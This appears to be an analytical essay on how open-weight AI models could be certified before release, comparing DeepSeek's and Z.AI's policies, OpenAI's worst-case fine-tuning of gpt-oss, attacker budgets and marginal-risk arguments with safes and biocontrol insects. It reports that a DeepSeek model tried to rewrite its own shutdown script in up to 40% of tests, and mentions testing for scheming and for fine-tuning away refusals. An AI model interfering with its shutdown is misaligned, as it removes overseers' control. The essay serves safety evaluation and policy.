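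程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. At L2, DeepSeek gives priority to measures that still work after release, which favours changes to the weights over filters on a server. For each hazard, it records the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its source, and how much risk the release adds, both by itself and on top of earlier releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

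The evaluators ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the risk enough, 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* for the Beijing News. For an open-weight model, the answer about capability is the most useful, because users can change the model's inclinations and safeguards after they download it. A model that can deceive people but is not inclined to may be reasonable to host, but once its weights are released, that inclination offers little protection against someone who wants to train it away.

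DeepSeek also tests every open-weight candidate without its server-side safeguards. An evaluation that Concordia AI published in November, at DeepSeek's request, included a test of whether a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite the shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them. A certifier who had examined only the hosted service would have underestimated the downloadable model's rate by a factor of more than three.

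However, switching off a filter is a much milder test than fine-tuning, because it reproduces what an ordinary user gets by downloading the file and running it unchanged. An attacker who means to do serious damage is unlikely to stop at the unmodified version, and the published accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention any test in which evaluators fine-tune the model to make it as dangerous as they can.

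If DeepSeek goes ahead, each model card will include a statement that the company assessed the model under the policy. According to 程, the statement must also give the areas of risk covered, a summary of the results including any external ones, the main conclusions, and the reasons for the decision to release. This resembles a certificate, except that DeepSeek issues it itself. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, so their involvement is optional.

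### Whether anyone can measure a margin

A bridge's safety margin is a ratio of two quantities in the same unit. Engineers know roughly what load a beam will carry because they have broken similar beams, and they design for a fraction of that load. AI assessors have to compare benchmark scores with a description of a disaster. There is no agreed way to convert one into the other, so the margin is a matter of opinion, however carefully they record it. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full margin analyses.

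Even the choice of tier involves judgement, as the scores of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 show. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article, reproduces them from the company's model card. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it remained well behind both at exploiting vulnerabilities once it had found them. If DeepSeek's rules had applied, with those two closed models as the reference, GLM-5.3 would have reached L3 by the first measure but not the second, so somebody would have had to decide which skill mattered more.

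This is a serious weakness in the case for wider margins, but it does not favour narrower ones. Asking for no margin is also a judgement, because it assumes that the tests have found everything an attacker could do. The better remedy is for the certifier to set the measure and the size of the margin before testing starts. It might require the model to score below a published limit on a named test after a stated amount of fine-tuning, with the limit set well below the level that experts consider dangerous. The experts could still be wrong about that level, but readers would know what they had assumed, and nobody could shrink the margin after seeing the results.

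### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. The model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Its CyberGym score rose less, from 77.2 to 84.5.

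Z.AI first let vetted security partners try GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, including through the API. It published the weights last, on 28 August, later than it had announced. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the delay as two additional weeks of safety evaluation. Anyone can now run, fine-tune and sell products based on the model, although the licence requires a security review from companies with yearly revenue above $10 billion that want to offer it to others as a service.

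The episode shows that a company can delay the weights of a leading model for safety reasons and still publish them. It provides much less evidence that the delay made anyone safer. The public accounts describe the order of events but not what the partners found or what Z.AI changed as a result. They also omit what finding would have stopped the release, and if nothing would have, the partner stage was only a delay.

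Two weeks is also too short to catch a harm that emerges as slowly as rofecoxib's did, though it is long enough to catch a fault that appears in ordinary conversation, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did.

More fundamentally, staged access is best at finding the flaws that matter least here. While a model is hosted, many honest users will run into its accidental faults, but the developer can partly correct those even after release. The developer can't do the same for deliberate misuse, and hosted access reveals little about that risk. Users can alter a hosted model's weights only through whatever fine-tuning the company sells, and they know the company may be watching.

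Developers can narrow this gap by giving trusted evaluators the weights themselves, in private, and asking them to attack the model as an outsider would. Tse and colleagues recommend audits with full access to the weights and internal states for this reason. A hosted stage also allows the company to collect one kind of evidence about misuse, because it can log what people try to do with the model. Neither measure can reproduce the effort of thousands of strangers over several years. Staging gives an assessor better evidence about the original model than about the versions other people will make from it.

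### Organisms that spread by themselves

Regulators already approve some things that nobody can recall, such as genetically modified organisms, which may breed and spread after release. The European Union's law on releasing them, Directive 2001/18/EC, acknowledges that the environmental effects may be irreversible. The directive therefore follows a "step by step" principle. Developers gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release, taking each step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones indicates that it is safe to continue. An organism must undergo satisfactory field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect before it can be considered for the market.

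Applying this principle to AI would turn Z.AI's sequence into a set of decisions, each with a result that could stop the process. But the principle works better for some organisms than for others. A company can grow a small plot of modified maize, keep it away from other maize and destroy it afterwards. It cannot do the same with a flying insect, so even a small release may be irreversible. Open-weight models are more like the insect. Hosted access is like the maize plot because the developer keeps control, but releasing the weights gives up all of that control, however many hosted stages come first.

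Weed control has a long record of such jumps. For more than a century, governments have released insects and other natural enemies of invasive plants, hoping they will establish themselves and control the weeds permanently. Before a release, scientists usually test each species in quarantine on other plants, starting with close relatives of the weed, to find out what else it will eat.

*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) reviewed 512 agents released around the world to control weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant adverse effect on non-target plants. It also graded the direct damage that 43 of the agents had done to 140 non-target plant species. Nearly 92% of these impacts were minimal or minor, three were moderate, seven were major and one was massive. A cactus moth and a thistle weevil caused the worst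 damage.

A failure rate below 1% would be well inside the 4.8% limit in the break-even example, even though no recall is possible. This is probably the best practical argument that assessment before release can be enough on its own. But "no known effect" depends on somebody having looked for one. Suckling and Sforza do think, however, that major damage to plant populations would usually have come to light. The figure also covers a century of practice with a stable method, while frontier open-weight models have a record of only a few years, during which they have changed enormously.

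The thistle weevil, *Rhinocyllus conicus*, is one of the exceptions. Scientists released it in North America in the late 1960s to attack invasive thistles from Europe and Asia. *Ecological Effects of an Insect Introduced for the Biological Control of Weeds* (Louda, Kendall and colleagues, 1997) reports that its damage to native thistles increased throughout 1992 to 1996, until it was attacking between 16% and 77% of the flowerheads on each plant. These flowerheads produced significantly fewer seeds, and native flies that depend on the same flowerheads were scarcer where weevils were common. The study recorded this harm more than twenty years after the release, when the insects could not be recalled.

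Tests before release had indicated that the weevil could feed on some native thistles, but the people who approved it expected it to prefer the invasive ones and set little value on the native ones. Suckling and Sforza believe that regulators would refuse both of the worst insects today. The assessors' mistake lay in what they counted as harm, so more testing would not have corrected it. An AI certifier could make the same mistake by running excellent tests for biological and cyber risks on a model that mainly does some other kind of damage.

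The comparison fails in one important respect, because no adversary redesigns a weevil. An insect's diet depends on its biology and usually changes slowly, so a test in quarantine remains informative for decades. People who want to misuse an AI model will look for exactly the changes that the assessor did not try, and share the ones that work. The record of weed control therefore supports strict testing for accidental harm much more than for misuse. (In another respect the weevil is worse. It multiplies by itself, while a model has to be copied and run by somebody, and GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory.)

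### What delay costs

Suckling and Sforza also insist that leaving a weed alone does certain and continuing damage, which regulators should weigh against the small risk from an insect. Delaying the release of an AI model likewise does harm that regulators should weigh. Tse and colleagues list people who benefit from open weights, including security teams that run models on their own machines to find flaws before attackers do, speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect, and researchers who need to see inside a model. A delay makes them all wait, while some attackers may already have equally good tools.

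The benefit lost to a delay depends on how long the model would have been useful. A one-year delay with no access gives up a tenth of the benefit if the model would have been useful for ten years, but half if it would have been useful for two, which is closer to the life of a leading AI model. With a 1% chance of danger and the same yearly benefit and harm as before, delaying a two-year model by a year would not be worthwhile even if the extra work exposed every danger. A two-week delay would be worthwhile if it exposed about 8% of dangerous models, and offering hosted access in the meantime would lower that threshold.

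So the objection is strong against long delays for models that are probably safe, but much weaker against short delays to run a specific test. It also applies more strongly to margins than to staged releases. A staged release ends with the weights in public if the results are good, whereas a margin that no leading model can meet amounts to a ban on publishing leading models. DeepSeek's L3 tier might have that effect, leaving the company's best models available only through its own servers.

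## The case for certifying resistance to a named attacker

The issuer of a certificate can state that a model withstood an attacker with a certain amount of skill, time, money, data and computing power, without promising that the model is safe or would withstand anyone stronger. These limits on the attacker are the attack budget. An assessor can test such a claim by hiring people who fit the description and seeing how far they get. This avoids some of the difficulty with safety margins, because nobody can test the distance between a benchmark score and a disaster in the same way.

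### Safes rated in minutes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing company, has tested safes against burglary since 1923. A retailer's guide, Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, explains how the ratings work. To earn a TL-15 rating, a safe must hold out for 15 minutes against technicians with hand tools, drills, punches, hammers and devices that apply pressure. A TL-30 safe must last 30 minutes against the same tools plus power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. The safe fails if the technicians open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, so a 15-minute test can take much longer. UL also lets the technicians study the manufacturer's blueprints and take a safe apart before the test.

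The ratings have explicit limits. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* states that TL-15 and TL-30 cover only the door and front face, and that a rating for all six sides requires a separate class. Torches and explosives also have separate classes. One safe can also have a different resistance time for each kind of attack. A US rule on storing controlled drugs, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, requires small stocks to be kept in a safe or cabinet that resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, entry without visible traces for 30 man-minutes, and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours.

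Blaze (2004) wrote in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that this way of describing attackers was far more sophisticated than anything in computer security, but he warned against reading too much into the minutes. They don't predict how long a burglary will take, because few burglars have a laboratory, the best tools and the blueprints. Safe and Vault Store reports that professionals opening safes for their owners often need one to eight hours. The minutes aren't a guaranteed minimum either, since somebody may invent a better tool. Blaze treats them as guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another.

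The store suggests keeping up to $100,000 in a TL-15 safe without a burglar alarm and up to $200,000 with one. A few minutes of delay are worth paying for because they give someone time to respond to the alarm. No alarm goes off when an attacker works on a downloaded model in private, so resistance is worth less unless other people use the time to prepare.

### Scoring an attack on an IT product

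Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Its evaluators score how demanding an attack is, which they call its attack potential. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the factors they score: time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment, and the window of opportunity, meaning how long the attacker can get at the product. Evaluators add up the points for each factor, so two very different attacks can get the same total. For example, one might need an expert for a week and the other a less skilled person for some months.

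The total puts the attack into one of five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. Each certificate covers attackers up to a stated category. An evaluation at level AVA_VAN.2, for example, covers only attackers with Basic potential. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators needn't test whether stronger attackers would succeed. But another version of the note, from FMV, the Swedish defence agency that runs the certification body, requires them to report any remaining weakness they find that an attacker one category higher could exploit. This would be a good rule for AI certifiers to copy, because a model that barely resisted its stated attacker is riskier than one that resisted easily, and a pass alone doesn't distinguish between them.

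Scoring an attack with the same factors shows how little protects an open-weight model. The attacker has the whole product, can make as many copies as they like to experiment on, and can work undisturbed for years. Access and opportunity therefore add nothing to the score. Knowledge adds only a little, because the weights are public, though the training data usually isn't. Only time, expertise and equipment (here mostly computing power) can add much.

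### Describing the attacker

AI developers have mostly described attackers loosely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The AI company Magic gave the most specific description, a talented computer science undergraduate who takes three months and spends $1 million on computing power. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and four described no attacker. Major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published nothing on the subject.

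Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers run from under a day to more than six months. Zhang based the money tiers on what real attacks have cost. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on making sarin.

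Two attackers can be about equally capable overall and still call for different tests, so an assessor who describes both as "moderately capable" might run a test that suits neither. Zhang's examples include a microbiologist with graduate training who works alone for several months, with a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, and a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million who want a result within a week. The microbiologist knows the subject and would use a model mainly for planning, while the criminals would use it to learn about their targets.

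Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four types. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools. Skilled developers fine-tune models on a single machine using public software. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. This list is easier to use than Zhang's tiers but contains no budgets. A certifier could use it to decide which attackers to cover, then use Zhang's tiers to fill in the details.

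### A claim with every field filled in

Here is what a complete claim might look like. The model and the results are invented, and the tiers are Zhang's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Model M, version 1.0, identified by the checksum of its weights file |
| Technical sophistication | Able to change a model's weights (tier 4 of 5) |
| Knowledge of the subject | Graduate training in microbiology (tier 3 of 5) |
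| Organisation | Four to twelve people with an informal leader (tier 2 of 5) |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available equipment and rented computers (tier 1 of 4) |
| Money | Up to $50,000 for equipment and services (tier 2 of 5) |
| Time | Up to one month (tier 3 of 5) |
| Starting material | The published weights and public data, but no copy that anyone else has modified |
| What counts as success | The modified model correctly answers at least half of 200 unpublished questions on dangerous pathogens |
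| Result | Two test teams each used the full budget, and the better one reached 34% |
| Date of test | November 2026 |

The row on success, like the six-square-inch hole, defines what counts as a successful attack. Without it, the test teams and the developer could argue afterwards about whether the attack had worked. Zhang suggests that developers fix the attacker's profile before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial before they know its results. An outside body would then check that the tests matched the profile and record both in a public register. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed against a $50,000 attacker could quietly certify it against a $5,000 one.

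Two failed attacks are weak evidence on their own. If attempts by such groups were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on their success rate at about 78%, because 0.22² is roughly 0.05. UL can rely on few attempts because its technicians have advantages that burglars lack, which makes their failures more informative. An AI certifier would have to give its test teams similar advantages, for instance by telling them how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards.

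### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test along these lines before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned the model to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

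After fine-tuning, the model refused almost no dangerous requests and kept its general abilities. The study therefore provides no evidence of tamper resistance. It is reassuring only about what the model still couldn't do without its safeguards.

Fine-tuning greatly raised scores on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one of four biology tests and worse on the other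 three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It was generally the most capable of the four in biology, often by a small margin, and it beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points on SecureBio's tests. But the team did not fine-tune the other three, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could get out of them.

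Fine-tuning barely helped in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the test tasks and there were no refusals to remove. Every version scored below o3, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

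According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even this fine-tuning had not brought the model to High capability in either area. OpenAI then published the weights.

The test had real strengths as a basis for a certificate. OpenAI used its own training software, which gave its staff an advantage over most attackers with the same money, just as blueprints help UL's technicians. But the description of the attacker was incomplete, because it set a computing budget but no limit on time or team size. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their specialist dataset was fairly small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might do better. OpenAI was also testing its own product, apart from SecureBio's part in the work.

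These results are dated, since o3 is long out of date as a yardstick. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at the same pace. Their method still has supporters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls worst-case fine-tuning tests a crucial step for open-weight releases, and Tse and colleagues agree. It is harder to judge what developers do in practice. The public accounts of Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 name neither an attacker nor a budget, so readers can't tell what attacks the model withstood.

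### One modified copy can supply everyone

The most serious objection to certifying models the way safes are certified is that someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified copy, and then nobody else has to repeat the work. A burglar who opens a TL-15 safe, by contrast, has opened only that safe.

Suppose 500 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success. If each group attacks a different safe, they will open about five safes. If they all attack the same model, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and one success is enough to supply everyone. To bring that chance down to 5%, each group's chance would have to be about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, an assessor would need to see roughly 30,000 attempts without a success to establish a figure that low.

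Independence is a big assumption, because many groups will use the same published methods, and a method that fails for one group will probably fail for the rest. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that nobody can remove the safeguards, and thinks each group has a 10% chance if they can be removed. Any one group's chance is still 1%, but the chance that somebody succeeds is now only about 10%. Groups that share what they learn will raise that chance again. The 99.3% figure shows how misleading it would be to quote the odds for one attacker as the odds that the safeguards will last, but it is not a forecast for any real model.

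A single method can defeat a whole class of safes too. *Hacking Electronic Safes* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a researcher who had found a way to open, without special hardware, almost any safe with a Securam Prologic lock. A thief who knows the method must still get into the building and reach each safe, but no comparable barrier protects the second copy of a model.

Sharing also weakens the case for describing attackers one at a time. Zhang's microbiologist lacks the skill to change a model's weights, so a certifier might reasonably conclude that the safeguards would hold against this person. But once a professional team published a modified copy, the microbiologist could download it. Tse and colleagues therefore think that how the four types of attacker interact matters more than any one type.

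### Running costs and delay

One reply is that a modified copy may be free to download but expensive to run. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from modifying the largest models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because these models need so much computing power and expertise. GLM-5.3, for instance, needs 217 GB of memory, which would take three 80 GB Nvidia H100 cards. At the price Zhang gives, about $40,000 a card, they would cost about $120,000. Nearly all of the forty European plots cost less than half that each.

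But attackers can rent the cards by the hour instead of buying them. Whoever modified the model could also run it as a paid service, so customers would need no hardware. Running costs are a real obstacle to someone who wants a model working around the clock, such as a gang attacking thousands of computers. They matter much less to someone who needs a few good answers, and hardly at all for small models.

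A better reply is that safes were only meant to delay burglars. Suppose each of the 500 groups has a 1% chance of success per year, again independently. The average wait for the first success is then about ten weeks. If better safeguards cut each group's chance to 0.1% per year, the average wait rises to about two years, which may be most of a leading model's useful life. The safeguards still fail eventually, but by then many people will have switched to newer models. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

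Delay is only useful if someone uses the time, for example to repair the software flaws that the model could help attackers find. The issuer of a certificate can't promise that anyone will. To estimate the delay, the issuer would also have to assume that attacks won't get cheaper, though they probably will.

### Which attacker to name

The objection about sharing weakens some claims much more than others. If only refusals prevent misuse of a model's dangerous ability, sharing one modified copy removes that protection for everyone. The UK AI Security Institute reports that attackers can undo current tamper-resistant training within minutes, so a certificate that relied on refusals would be worth very little. If the model still lacks the ability after determined fine-tuning, a shared copy without refusals is far less dangerous. OpenAI made this second kind of claim about gpt-oss.

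A certifier should therefore certify what attackers can get the model to do, and make no claim that the refusals will last. The named attacker should be the strongest one who might plausibly publish the result, because all the others can then use it. The budget in the invented claim for Model M, $50,000 and one month, is too small. A stronger version might read: "Starting from the published weights, a professional team that spent $5 million over six months could not get the model to answer half of the test questions." Following the Common Criteria rule, the certifier would also report any sign that a somewhat larger budget would have been enough.

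This version holds up reasonably well against the objection about sharing, since it already assumes that the refusals are gone and the modified copy is public. But many small developers could not pay for a test on that scale, and the certifier might have to reserve it for models near the frontier. The claim also does not cover governments and companies that can spend as much as the developer did, or communities of attackers who build on one another's work for years.

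The certifier can at least name these attackers. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model. Zhang reports that the company could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still restrict access to Opus 4.6 if the model turned out to give such help. Someone certifying an open-weight model would be admitting the same thing about a model that such a programme could already have downloaded.

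## The case for certifying only that a release adds little risk

An assessor can compare a model with what people can already get, rather than judge how dangerous it is in absolute terms. If a stronger model is free to download, publishing a weaker one gives an attacker very little. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to that already posed by available models and other tools. On this view, a certificate should state only that the marginal risk is small.

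### Added risk and the benefits on the other side

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. The assessor describes the threat and the people behind it, then works out how much of this misuse already happens without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The assessor next presents the evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easy it would be to defend against any new risk, and states the assumptions made.

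Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. In the first, the search for software vulnerabilities, they judged the added risk to be low because attackers had used automated tools for this for years and defenders could use AI models for the same purpose. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to such tools than attackers. In the second, sexual images of real people made without their consent, the added risk was considerable. Photoshop had long made these images possible, but fine-tuned open models let people with no skill produce them, and victims had already suffered clear harm.

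The NTIA used a narrower definition in its 2024 report. A risk from open weights counts as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technology, and the risk from weights that are already public. Meta and Microsoft supported comparing risks in this way, but so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The agency also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, though people who quote the definition tend to leave this warning out.

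Supporters of this view weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers can repeat an experiment years later on a published model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Open weights also let more people decide how a model should behave and help smaller firms compete. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a small model on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

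But if an equally good open model already exists, the broadcaster could probably have used that one, so the new release adds little benefit as well as little risk. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks, so a finding of low marginal risk does not settle whether to publish.

Developers of open-weight models have taken up the idea. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, consider the added risk minimal if a model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They would ask for the most intensive testing when a release is more capable than the best closed models, and only simplified testing when it is well below them.

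### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026 and explained the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond that from open-weight models already available. It also considered whether they might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, since people can customise them and they accept images and sound as well as text.

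The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, including whether the models could apply what they knew in realistic settings. Other tests used direct requests for harmful content or gave the models tools to act with. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general breaches of the company's rules for the models. Handshake AI tested how they responded to vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to get them to help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could detect that they were being tested. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing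 open-weight models allowed, and those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. This test was apparently milder than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which also used specialist data to try to make the model more capable. The Thinking Machines test shows what the Inkling models could do once they stopped refusing, but it provides much less evidence about what an attacker could teach them.

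### What the finding asserts

Thinking Machines concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose". This means that someone who downloads Inkling probably gains no important dangerous ability that they couldn't already get from those models. The company did not claim that Inkling is safe, and it said that refusals are not a durable safeguard. It also did not claim that the risk from existing models is acceptable, and its conclusion could be true even if all of them could help criminals break into hospital networks.

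A certifier would need to replace "likely", "material" and "existing" with a probability, a threshold and a list of models. Thinking Machines' post includes none of these and describes the results without scores. The four outside organisations did their own testing, but the company drew the conclusion.

The list of models matters most for safeguards, because having safeguards no weaker than those of a poorly protected model means little. One obvious candidate in July was Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

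One advantage of comparisons over safety margins is that nobody has to convert a test score into the probability of a disaster, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out. If a test is too easy, both models look more dangerous than they are, but their order stays the same. The errors may not be equal, though, because the new model might be better than the older one at recognising when it is being tested.

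### When a rival will publish an equal model

So far the comparison has been with models already public. Some developers would also count models that others are about to publish. The break-even model shows what difference this makes.

Take the same yearly benefit *B*, yearly harm *H* and chance of danger *p* as before, but suppose another developer will publish an equally useful and equally dangerous model *m* years later, whatever the first developer does. After that, people get the benefit and the harm either way, so the first release makes a difference only for *m* years. Without a recall, its expected value is

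(1 − *p*)*Bm* − *p*(*H* − *B*)*m*

and it breaks even when

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *B* / (*H* − *B*)

The *m* cancels, just as the model's useful life *T* did when there was no rival. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 21, the tolerable chance of danger is still 4.8%, whether the rival is a week or ten years behind. A closer rival only lowers the stakes. If *m* is three months, releasing a dangerous model does a net harm of 20 × 0.25, or 5, compared with 200 if *m* is ten years.

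A recall after *d* years reduces the harm only if it happens before the rival publishes, that is, if *d* is less than *m*. The break-even odds with a recall are therefore *Bm* divided by the product of (*H* − *B*) and the shorter of *d* and *m*.

| When the rival publishes | Tolerable chance of danger with a recall after 6 months | Tolerable chance without a recall |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 4.8% | 4.8% |
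| After 6 months | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| After 1 year | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| After 2 years | 17% | 4.8% |
| Not within 10 years | 50% | 4.8% |

This is the best argument against holding open-weight models to a stricter standard on the grounds that nobody can recall them. In a fast race, a recall that takes six months is useless anyway. But the argument doesn't cover faults that a developer would notice quickly. If the developer could roll back a hosted model after two weeks and the rival is three months behind, the tolerable chance of danger for the hosted model is about 25%, so the open-weight model is still at a large disadvantage.

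This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will publish "whatever the first developer does". Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival would notice the danger and never publish. Releasing a dangerous model then has a 90% chance of adding three months of harm and a 10% chance of adding ten years, which averages about 1.2 years. Releasing a safe model still adds only three months of benefit, because the rival would publish a safe model anyway. The break-even odds fall to 0.25/(20 × 1.225), or about 1 to 98, and the tolerable chance of danger falls from 4.8% to 1%. A developer who argues that somebody else will publish anyway must therefore be very sure that this would happen even if the model were dangerous.

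### How far apart the models are

In 2026, several groups measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and a few longer exercises in which a model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. It also has an index for hacking, which Barry used for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a further estimate, from a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

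| Source | What was compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
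| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall ability | 93 days on 3 December |

The estimates all put the gap at months, but they differ on where it is widest. Epoch AI's figures put open models further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February in hacking but one from December overall. A certifier should therefore use an estimate for the specific danger being assessed. The hacking gap seems to have narrowed, since AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not try to get the best possible performance out of them.

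These figures measure how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, but *m* is the wait for another open-weight model of equal ability. Raschka's figures allow a rough estimate of *m* for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall. Closed models took 84 days to get from the score of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, to Kimi's score. If American open-weight developers move at the same speed, *m* for Kimi is nearly three months, though it may be shorter if another Chinese company matches Kimi first.

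When Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score, had already been available for almost four weeks. Thinking Machines described Inkling similarly, saying that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas. A comparison with models already released is a much firmer basis for a certificate than a forecast of what a competitor will do.

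### A baseline that rises with each release

Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. Suppose a certifier passes any model that adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten such releases, the risk could be up to 63% above its original level (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every certificate was true.

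The certifier might not even notice the step from one release to the next. If two models each answer 200 questions and get about a third of them right, chance alone can easily separate their scores by five percentage points. A model that gave 5% more correct answers would score less than two points higher. The certifier could therefore find "no measurable difference" at every release in the series.

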